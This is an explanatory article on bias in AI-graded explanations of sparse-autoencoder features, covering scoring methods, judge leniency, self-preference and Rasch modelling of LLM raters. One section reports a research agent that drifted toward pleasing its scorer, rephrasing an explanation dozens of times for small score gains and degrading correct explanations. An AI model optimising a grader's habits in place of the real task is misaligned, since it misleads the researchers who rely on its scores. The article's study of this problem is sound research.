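# Judge bias in AI-graded explanations of AI internals

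## How one AI system explains a feature and another grades the explanation

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in a sentence or two, what the internal parts of other language models respond to. One model writes the description, and another model, or sometimes the same one, grades it. Researchers use the grades to decide which parts of a model they understand and which method of breaking a model into parts works best. Human examiners differ in how generously they mark, and a good impression on one criterion can affect their marks on the others. If language models grade in similar ways, every grade partly reflects the grader's habits as well as the quality of the description.

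### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. Early work studied single neurons, the basic units of the network. The standard view is that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in one sentence.

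A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list in a form that should be easier to describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a paper on diagnosing failed explanations, give the usual recipe, which comes down to two equations:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the original list, f is a much longer list with one entry per feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x from f. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. W, V, b and c are numbers that the SAE learns in training. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active entries, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are above zero on any given input. Each feature corresponds to one direction in the original space of activations, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

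Training does not label features, so a researcher has to guess what a feature means from the text on which it is active. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably tracks mathematics, and one active on "freind" and "adress" probably tracks misspellings.

### Why people cannot grade them all

An SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and researchers train separate SAEs for different layers of the same model. According to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect features by hand typically look at about a hundred. For *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better SAEs, three annotators predicted activations for 30 features, and each made 450 predictions, or 15 per feature. At that rate, one person would have to make about 3.9 million predictions to cover an SAE with 262,144 features.

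In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that it could explain and score 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, for $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Using a model as the judge is one approach to the wider problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a given task requires. Feature explanations are an easier case in one respect, since a person with enough time can usually check any single one, so the shortage is of time more than skill. But using a model as the judge has the same weakness in both cases. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a language model standing in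 for human evaluators may fail as an overseer because of its own hidden biases.

### The first version, from 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the explain-and-score procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they applied it to single neurons. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure's three roles. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, supplies the neurons. The explainer, GPT-4, receives the 20 excerpts out of 50,000 that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the explanation and some text and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

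OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Slightly more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI said that, "according to GPT-4", the high-scoring explanations account for most of what the neuron does at its most active, but GPT-4 had also written those explanations. The team did confirm that people prefer the explanations that score well, partly to rule out that the explainer and simulator were communicating in a way that humans could not follow. It also devised a stricter test, which puts the simulated activations back into the subject model and measures how much the model's output changes. That test took a lot of compute, so most of the published scores are correlations.

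These scores and the models used are now out of date. Researchers still follow the same sequence of explaining, predicting and comparing, mostly for SAE features instead of neurons.

### One feature, step by step

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the current pipeline with a real feature. To collect text, they first ran 10 million tokens from a public training corpus through the subject model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. The example feature was active in snippets containing "will return to", "a return of responsibility", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

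Next, an explainer model looks for the pattern. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which received 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed after each snippet. Its explanation of the example feature described prepositions and verbs "denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift".

The scorer then receives that sentence together with other snippets. The illustration has five snippets: one about needing to go back, one about the term "regression", one about game species that someone drove away, one containing a baritone's name and one about students. The scorer answers yes to the first three and no to the last two, and a program compares these answers with the recorded activations. Since the scorer isn't given those activations, a vague or mistaken explanation should lead it to answer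 more snippets incorrectly.

### The scoring methods

In simulation scoring, the method from 2023, the scorer predicts a strength for every token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. With a for the true activation on a token, p for the predicted one, and a bar for the mean, the score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than chance. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and EleutherAI argued that it also favours broad explanations. Its example was a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, yet a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the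 cases with "won't". EleutherAI therefore proposed treating an explanation as a classifier, which should pick out most of the text on which the feature is active and exclude the rest.

Two methods follow from this idea. In detection, the scorer reads whole snippets and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The feature is active on the marked tokens in some snippets but not in others. Paulo and colleagues estimate that both methods are at least five times cheaper than simulation.

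Embedding scoring uses a small network to turn the explanation and each snippet into vectors. The similarity between the vectors is used to predict whether the snippet activates the feature, so no language model has to judge the match. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen activating snippet is more similar to the explanation than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

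Purity, one of four measures that Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced, turns the comparison round. A language model rates snippets of ordinary text for how clearly they express the concept in the explanation: 0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear. The procedure discards the 1s and ranks the other snippets by how strongly the feature was active on them. It then computes the average precision:

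AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

At each cut-off j in the ranking, pⱼ is the share of snippets above the cut-off that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept snippets that are above it. A purity near 1 means that the strongest activations are almost all on snippets that express the concept. This method treats the judge model's ratings as the truth and the activations as predictions, so when the judge misrates a snippet, the activations are scored against a wrong label.

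Paulo and colleagues also define two less common scores. Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation, placed before a snippet, raises the probability that a language model assigns to the snippet. Intervention scoring tests an explanation of a feature's effects. The experimenters amplify the feature while the subject model writes, then measure how well the explanation fits the resulting text.

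The methods can give the same explanation very different scores. One feature in the data is active mainly on the word "is", and the explainer described it as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. That explanation scored 0.90 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection. The scorer recognises a linking verb when the marks highlight "is", but the description is too vague for it to identify which whole sentences activate the feature. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and only 0.28 for embedding.

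### Rubric judges

Some researchers skip the prediction task and ask a model for a rating. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) receives a reference explanation and a set of snippets with the most active tokens marked, and rates, among other things, how consistent the activations are on a scale from 1 to 5. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sent each feature's top snippets to GPT-4o, which returned a description, a type and a score in one reply. An SAE's interpretability score was the mean over 100 features.

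Anyone can check whether a scorer is wrong, because the feature either was active on the snippet or was not. There is no comparable fact against which to check a rubric judge's rating of 4 out of 5. The nearest substitute is to compare the judge's ratings with those of human raters, as the *ScopeSAE* team did for its annotations, but human raters' time is limited.

### Leniency

Severity and leniency are a judge's tendencies to grade low or high regardless of the quality of what it grades. A lenient rubric judge gives 4s where another judge gives 3s. A scorer doesn't assign grades, because its score comes from comparing its answers with real activations. A lenient scorer is one that readily answers yes.

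How much a scorer's leniency affects the score depends on the mix of snippets and on the formula. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, stores fuzzing runs with 20 activating and 5 non-activating snippets, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026). Suppose two scorers grade the same explanations on such runs. The lenient one accepts 90% of the activating snippets and 40% of the non-activating ones, while the strict one accepts 60% and 10%.

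| Scorer | Activating accepted, of 20 | Non-activating accepted, of 5 | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Strict | 12 | 0.5 (an average over runs) | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating snippets accepted and the share of non-activating snippets rejected. It is 0.75 for both the lenient scorer, (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, and the strict one, (0.6 + 0.9) / 2. Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, which is 21 out of 25 (0.84) for the lenient scorer and 16.5 out of 25 (0.66) for the strict one. The explanations are identical, so the gap of 0.18 comes entirely from the lenient scorer accepting snippets more readily on a test with four times as many activating snippets as non-activating ones. With 5 activating and 20 non-activating snippets, the two plain accuracies would be reversed.

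Balanced accuracy removes the effect in this example only because the lenient scorer loses as much accuracy on non-activating snippets as it gains on activating ones. The gain can be larger than the loss, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of a corpus. A randomly drawn non-activating snippet therefore seldom fits the explanation, and even a lenient scorer will reject it. If the lenient scorer accepted 90% of activating snippets and 10% of non-activating ones, and the strict scorer accepted 60% and none, their balanced accuracies would be 0.90 and 0.80. AUC doesn't correct this when the scorer answers only yes or no, because it then equals balanced accuracy.

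Judge bias affects the other methods differently. If a simulator adds a point to every prediction, or doubles them all, the Pearson correlation doesn't change. In purity scoring, a feature unrelated to the concept would by chance score roughly the share of 2s the judge gives, so a judge that gives more 2s raises that chance score. A judge's severity also depends partly on its instructions. The purity prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) includes the instruction "If uncertain, choose a lower rating".

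Researchers often defend a choice of judge by showing that its scores correlate with another judge's. For instance, *C²R* rescored its explanations with GPT-5 and found correlations above 0.81 with the original scores from GPT-5-mini. This is decent evidence that the two models order the explanations similarly, but it provides no evidence about leniency, since the correlation would be the same if GPT-5 had added 0.1 to every score.

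### Halo and the same-family effect

Halo occurs when an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities, making the ratings correlate more than the qualities do. Rubric judges are the obvious place to look for it. The *SAEVerbalizer* prompt asks for three judgements about a feature in one reply, and a judge that liked the explanation might raise all three. Halo would be less direct in a scorer, which might answer yes more often in both detection and fuzzing when an explanation is fluent and confident. A high correlation between two scores does not prove halo, however. Detection and fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 in Paulo and colleagues' data, but good explanations should do well on both. Puri and colleagues compute purity and another measure, responsiveness, from the same ratings, so one misjudged snippet affects both numbers even without halo.

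The same-family effect is the extra score an explanation gets when the explainer and judge are the same model or come from the same developer's line of models. Suppose scorer A gives model A's explanations an average of 0.80 and model B's 0.70. Model A may simply write better explanations. But if scorer B gives the same two sets 0.74 and 0.72, model A's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, and this 0.08 difference is a sign of a same-family effect. General leniency in scorer A doesn't affect the difference, because it raises both of that scorer's averages.

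Researchers commonly use the same model to write and grade explanations, which invites self-preference. In *From Input to Output* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro does both, and the paper warns that the outputs may inherit the model's biases. Kim and colleagues used Llama as one of three explainers and as the only scorer. They acknowledge the risk of self-preference but argue that classification tasks reduce it, since the scorer doesn't give an opinion of the text. This is a good argument against a preference for one's own prose, but a weaker one against the effect of shared vocabulary, because Llama may interpret "directional movement" in the same sense in which it wrote the phrase and therefore answer more snippets correctly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model instead each write explanations and test the other's. This keeps any same-family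 bonus out of the scores but also leaves no way to measure one.

### Feature, explanation or judge

Papers report these scores as measures of how interpretable a feature or a whole SAE is. Paulo and Belrose (2025) object in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that the method makes it hard to separate the interpretability of the features from the writing and grading of the explanations. A score of 0.74 can reflect the explanation or the judge as well as the feature.

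One feature in Paulo and colleagues' data activates on words related to buffers. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects, and this explanation scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it added buffer zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The first two scores alone would have made the feature seem less interpretable than it is. For another feature, which concerns food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced the better explanation, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample produced a muddled explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection.

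Other low scores come from the feature itself. Puri and colleagues show one that responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so no short description could score well. They also show a feature for the phrase "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt"; here the feature is fine but the label is poor. Their four measures are meant to distinguish such cases, but all four rely on a language model for ratings or test sentences. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama 70B on identical explanations.

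Paulo and Belrose's intruder test uses no explanation. The judge sees four snippets that activate a feature and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out, so the score depends on the judge but not on an explainer. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy, though human accuracy was mostly higher. Because the judge gives no yes-or-no answers, generosity cannot affect the score. The gap therefore looks like a difference in skill, although a less skilled judge and a severe one would look the same in a table of scores.

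## Expert explanations that scored below a model's own

In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers explain features by hand and found that these explanations scored well below a language model's. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and also did the grading. The researchers' low scores could therefore reflect weaker explanations or bias in the judge.

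### Three ways to explain 27 features

The features came from an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of Gemma-2-9b. The baseline explanations came from Delphi, the open-source library that runs Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and rejected 19. Seven didn't distinguish what the feature responds to from what it doesn't, and seven described input patterns although the feature seemed to be about the model's output. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long, including one of 89 words.

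They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could look up weak as well as strong activations, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the feature while the subject model generated text, and score its own drafts. The human experts used Neuronpedia, where they also tested prompts and amplified features. All three sets of explanations went through the same tests.

| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
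|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mean of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won, of 27 | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The study's summary reports 58% for the experts against 82% and 84% for the other methods, but that compares the experts' detection score with the other methods' means. The experts' mean was 67.6%, against 81.6% and 83.8% for the others. The gap is still large, especially in detection, where the experts scored 27.1 points below Delphi.

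One feature is active in the phrase "so far". Delphi's explanation was that phrase alone, and it scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's explanation added "thus far" and "to date", named the active word in each phrase, and scored 59%. The scorer probably misapplied the longer explanation, perhaps by looking for all three phrases at once, since a correct reading would still accept every snippet containing "so far". Even if the expert was wrong about the other two phrases, they are too rare in random text to lower the score much.

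### Four readings of the gap

The experts' explanations may simply have been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne think they were better, because the experts wrote them to meet the study's five criteria, which include covering edge cases and stating effects on the output. But meeting those criteria doesn't make an explanation correct. The expert explanation of another feature, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% in detection and 26.5% in fuzzing. If half the snippets were activating, a scorer that rejected everything would still get 50%, so scores this low would mean the explanation pointed the scorer to the wrong snippets. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand.

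Another possibility is that the explanations were accurate but hard for the scorer to apply. Over 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples and look much noisier. An expert who tries to cover them has to add qualifications, which are hard to turn into a yes or no. Explanations of a feature's effect on the output are also hard to apply. One expert's explanation, that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. To use the expert's explanation, the scorer has to guess what the subject model was about to predict. EleutherAI had described this difficulty in 2024, using the example of a feature that promotes gendered pronouns.

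Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no clean explanation, which would limit any method's score. They call their result weak evidence for this, and it is weak because all three methods explained the same features, so a lack of clean explanations alone would not put the experts so far behind. They also sorted the features by the share of activation that falls on the single most common token. The experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5% on the five most concentrated features, compared with 59.5% and 76.2% on the five most diffuse. Both scored lower on the diffuse features, but the experts trailed Delphi by about as much on the concentrated ones, which should be the easiest to describe.

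Finally, the scorer may do better with text like its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets that scored well, and studies of other grading tasks have found that models can favour their own output.

A single scorer can't decide between these readings. Write q for the quality of a set of explanations and m for how well its style suits this particular scorer. The scorer's general leniency and the difficulty of the features affect both sets, so to a first approximation they cancel out of the difference between the experts and Delphi:

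58.0 − 85.1 = (q_experts − q_Delphi) + (m_experts − m_Delphi) = −27.1

The experts' explanations may have scored 27.1 points lower because they were worse, because they suited the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, less well, or both. Testing more features would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't separate these causes. Separating them would require scorers from other developers to grade the same explanations, and even then, a difficulty shared by all the scorers would look like low quality.

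### What the embedding scores add

Embedding scoring is the closest the study comes to an independent check, and on it the experts were only 1.6 points behind Delphi. This method doesn't require a model to apply the explanation as a rule, so qualifications can't confuse it in the same way. The small gap suggests that the experts had the right subject matter and that their explanations weren't simply bad.

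A near-tie on embedding doesn't prove that the expert explanations were as good as Delphi's, since an explanation can get the topic right but the conditions for activation wrong. Paulo and colleagues describe an explanation that mentioned verbs and prepositions of movement. It scored 0.74 in embedding, because most of the activating sentences did mention motion, but only 0.04 in simulation, because the simulator picked the wrong words. In their data, embedding scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings. Nor does a near-tie show whether the scorer handles long explanations poorly or is biased toward its own style, since either would lower detection and fuzzing scores without changing embedding scores.

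Some tests favour detailed explanations. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write text from an explanation, then measured how active the feature was on that text. For one feature, a long explanation naming the Dart programming language and several of its libraries produced text with an activation of 135.54, while Neuronpedia's vaguer explanation, about code and web development, produced text with an activation of 0. He and colleagues chose this example, and they had trained their explainer to do well on this kind of test. Even so, experts who specify exactly when a feature is active might do much better on such tests than on detection.

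### How the agent came to write like Delphi

The agent had the tools to investigate features as the experts did, but it used them less and less as its designers intended. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, it moved towards explanations in Delphi's style, because those scored well. It rarely amplified features, since knowing a feature's effect on the output doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating further. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then made it worse by refining it.

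Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the 0.81 correlation between the agent's and Delphi's scores as a sign that the two styles converged. This is poor evidence, because both explained the same features, and a hard feature would lower both scores whatever the style. Parkhamchuk and Payne's direct observation of the drift is better evidence. They also wrote a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation, and it scored higher than both Delphi and the agent. This casts doubt on a ceiling near 84%, although picking the best of several noisy scores raises the average even when the explanations are no better.

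A judge's biases matter more when the explainer can see the judge's scores. A preference for short phrases would distort the comparison anyway, but here it probably also changed what the agent wrote. *From Input to Output* had a related problem with its score for explanations of output effects. The first version rewarded an explanation for each promoted token it covered, so a very broad explanation could score highly. The paper then added a penalty for covering tokens that the feature suppresses.

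### Earlier results on explainers and scorers

Human explanations don't always score badly. Paulo and colleagues compared explainers and scorers on features of Gemma-2-9b, with Llama 3.1 70B in the other role each time. These are the median scores:

| What varied | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer: Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
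| Explainer: Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Explainer: human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Scorer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Scorer: Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Scorer: Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Human explanations of 100 features did as well as the best models' in fuzzing and detection, and better in simulation. So human authorship alone probably doesn't explain the 2026 result. The more likely cause is that the experts' explanations included edge cases and effects on the output, though the scorer and the subject model had also changed. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that people don't always write explanations to do well in fuzzing and detection, and that explanations people find good might need other tests.

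As a scorer, Claude produced higher simulation scores than Llama 70B but slightly lower detection scores, so neither was consistently more severe. Llama 8B produced the lowest scores throughout. Its row needs some caution because its fuzzing and detection figures as a scorer, including the quartiles, are identical to its figures as an explainer, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. In earlier experiments, EleutherAI also found that the scorer's size affects the score the same explanation receives.

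Paulo and colleagues also checked the scores against human judgement. People used a four-point scale to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular snippets, 700 in total. The scores' rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This supports using the scores to sort good explanations from bad ones, but a scorer with a correlation of 0.59 could easily underrate one style of explanation.

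### Severity and lack of skill

A severe judge understands the explanation and marks low anyway, whereas an unskilled judge fails to apply it. Both produce low averages, but they need different corrections. Suppose a scorer knows the answer for a share s of the snippets and guesses the rest, on a test where half the snippets are activating. Its expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

Suppose a strong scorer can work out 80% of the answers from a good explanation, 40% from a middling one and none from a useless one, and a weak scorer can work out half as many in each case.

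| Explanation | Strong scorer | Weak scorer | Weak scorer plus 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Useless | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The weak scorer's scores are 0.10 lower on average because its lack of skill pulls them towards chance, which lowers the scores of good explanations the most. Adding 0.10 to every score would correct a judge that marks everything down equally, but here it would still underrate the good explanation and would lift the useless one above chance. EleutherAI suggested estimating a calibration curve between scorers of different sizes. This could account for the uneven effect, but it couldn't separate explanations that the weak scorer failed to distinguish.

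Correlations help to distinguish a severe judge from an unskilled one, because a judge that is only severe still ranks features correctly. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Llama 8B was right 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy across features correlated at 0.58 to 0.65 with that of the four larger models, which correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. This pattern indicates a lack of skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 is not unskilled in general, since it reached 85.1% with Delphi's explanations. But it may be much less skilled with long, conditional explanations than with short ones, in which case its own weakness would look like a fault in the experts' explanations.

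Ratings by category can reveal severity more directly. Puri and colleagues compared five models with GPT-4o on its ratings of whether a snippet expresses a concept. These are the shares of GPT-4o's clear cases on which each model gave the same rating:

| Model | GPT-4o gave 0 (absent) | GPT-4o gave 2 (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 85.6% |
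| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 79.3% |

Llama-3.2-1B does badly in both columns, so it lacks skill. The last two rows look more like a difference in strictness. GPT-4o mini agrees with GPT-4o on more of the 0s, and Llama-3.3-70B agrees with it on more of the 2s. A judge can only disagree with a 0 by rating higher and with a 2 by rating lower, so GPT-4o mini is the stricter of the two. Puri and colleagues conclude that larger models give better evaluations, but they measured agreement with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini may share some of GPT-4o's rating tendencies.

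Scores from judges with different instructions may not be comparable. *RouterInterp* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to explain when a model sends tokens to particular sub-networks, and GPT-5.6 Luna to score the explanations. A rival method originally scored above 0.8 for most sub-networks on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. In the new test it averaged 0.383 on one model and 0.305 on another. The original scorer was told to accept a rough fit, while the new one was told to require a match in context. The mix of snippets also changed, so a scorer that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.67 on the original test and 0.26 on the new one.

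*From Input to Output* contains the largest recent comparison of judges. GPT-5.6-Sol regraded explanations of 250 Gemma-2-2B features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already graded. The judges' five-point ratings of how well an explanation links a feature's inputs to its outputs had a rank correlation of 0.649 and differed by an average of 0.531 points. The judges agreed on 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions. Two human researchers, who rated 40 of the features without seeing the scores, agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 95.0% and 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, which is good evidence that it is competent at this task. But the average difference between the two models' ratings ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Sol was consistently stricter or the two disagreed at random.

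## The many-facet Rasch model, applied to nine language models rating hate speech

To find out which of two judges is stricter, a researcher has to separate the judges' habits from the quality of what they graded, which is usually unknown. Examination boards have the same problem with human markers, and testing researchers built the many-facet Rasch model to solve it. The Rasch model uses only the ratings to estimate the quality of every object and the severity of every judge together. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to language models that rate social media comments for hate speech. Hate speech is far from feature explanations, but thousands of people had already rated the same comments, so the models could be placed on a human scale.

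### The equation

Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960. It gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly, which depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) described an extension with a term for the judge. In Sachdeva and Boudol's notation, slightly simplified, it is

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a judge gives an object a rating of k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next rating down. The terms on the right are:

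- θ, the measure of the object, which here is how hateful the comment is.
- δ, the difficulty of the item, meaning the question the judge answers. Fewer comments call for genocide than contain an insult, so the genocide question has a higher δ.
- α, the severity of the judge.
- τₖ, the threshold for moving up to category k, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

In this study, a higher rating means a more hateful comment, so a severe judge is less likely to call a comment hateful. A content moderator whom most people would call strict has a low severity α.

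The left side is a log-odds, measured in logits. At 0 logits the two ratings are equally likely. At 1 logit the higher of the two has a probability of 0.73, and at 2 logits it has a probability of 0.88.

In the simplest case, a yes/no question with δ and τ set to zero, the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − α)). A judge with a severity of −0.5 accepts an object at 1.0 logit with probability 0.82, because θ − α is 1.5. A judge with a severity of +0.5 accepts it with probability 0.62. For an object at 4.0 logits, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97. The one-logit difference in severity changes the probability much more for a borderline object, but the lenient judge's odds of accepting any object are always e¹, or 2.72, times the severe judge's.

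The equation makes strong assumptions. Each judge's severity must be the same for every object and every question. All judges must separate high objects from low ones equally sharply, which testing researchers call equal discrimination. And a single number must describe each object, however many questions the judges answer about it.

### Estimating severity without knowing quality

A program fits the model by searching for the values of θ, δ, α and τ that make the observed ratings most probable. It may seem odd that this can work when both the objects and the judges are unknown. The case of two judges, A and B, who answer the same yes/no question about the same objects shows why it does. Objects on which they agree reveal nothing about which of them is stricter. For the objects on which they disagree, the equation gives

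P(A yes, B no) / P(A no, B yes) = e^(α_B − α_A)

The object's measure has cancelled out. If A accepts 272 comments that B rejects, and B accepts 100 that A rejects, B is more severe than A by log(2.72), or one logit, whether the comments are mild or vicious. Rasch researchers call this property invariance, and it is their main reason for preferring this model.

The calculation only works if the judges have rated some of the same objects. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a teaching chapter by Thomas Eckes on language examinations, describes a design that fails. Two raters mark one group of candidates and two other raters mark another group. If the first pair gives lower marks, they may be stricter or their candidates may be weaker, and no analysis can determine which. A single candidate marked by all four raters is enough to connect them, although so little overlap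 makes the estimate imprecise. Judges A and C can also be connected indirectly, if each has rated some of the same objects as judge B.

Linacre, Wright and Lunz analysed a professional examination that met this condition. Fifteen judges marked 287 candidates, with three judges per candidate in combinations that kept changing. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33. After adjustment for severity, their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 logits. That difference is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.27 for estimates at this level, so the eight-point gap had come from the judges. This adjustment would be impossible in the study where a Qwen model and a Mistral model scored only each other's explanations, because no explanation had two scorers.

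### Fixing the origin and anchoring

Because the equation contains only differences, adding 1 to every object's measure and to every judge's severity leaves the predictions unchanged. The researcher therefore has to choose a zero point, often by setting the judges' average severity to zero. Severity is then relative to the panel, so nine equally lenient judges would all have a severity of zero.

Anchoring avoids this by fixing some values in advance, from a source outside the panel, and estimating the rest. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' measures and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. A severity of −0.5 then means half a logit below the human reference point, regardless of how the other models rate.

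### Fit statistics

The fitted model gives an expected value for each rating, so a researcher can check how far a judge departs from it. If x is the rating, e its expected value and w the variance that the model predicts for it, the standardised residual is z = (x − e) / √w. Two averages over a judge's N ratings are in common use:

outfit = Σz² / N

infit = Σwz² / Σw

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. If a judge rejects an object that it had a 0.99 chance of accepting under the Rasch model, z² is 99, so in a set of 100 ratings this one answer adds about 1 to the outfit. Infit gives the same answer a weight of only 0.0099. Outfit is therefore more sensitive to rare, very surprising ratings, while infit is more sensitive to an accumulation of smaller surprises.

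A value well above 1 indicates an erratic judge. A value well below 1 means that the ratings have less random variation than the model predicts, which can happen when a judge avoids the ends of the scale or answers every question from a single impression. A common rule is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), a small study of essay grading, used 0.7 to 1.3.

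Fit statistics can't detect a mistake that all the judges make. They compare each judge's ratings with expectations based on the whole panel, so a shared mistake ends up in the objects' measures and every judge appears to fit.

### How the models rated the comments

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, covering its sentiment, whether it insults or dehumanises a group, whether it calls for violence or genocide, and whether it is hate speech overall. The overall question has three response options and the others have five.

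Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine models the same questions. They used 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and a larger set of 5,990, each rated by at least four people who mostly agreed on which group the comment was about. Each model rated each comment once.

On a scale built only from the models' ratings, the 5,990 comments fell in nearly the same order as on the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further above the other questions than they do on the human scale, so the models needed much stronger evidence to agree that a comment contained any of these.

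To measure severity, Sachdeva and Boudol used the anchored fit on the 70 reference comments, which gave these values:

| Model | Severity (logits) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 |
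| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 |
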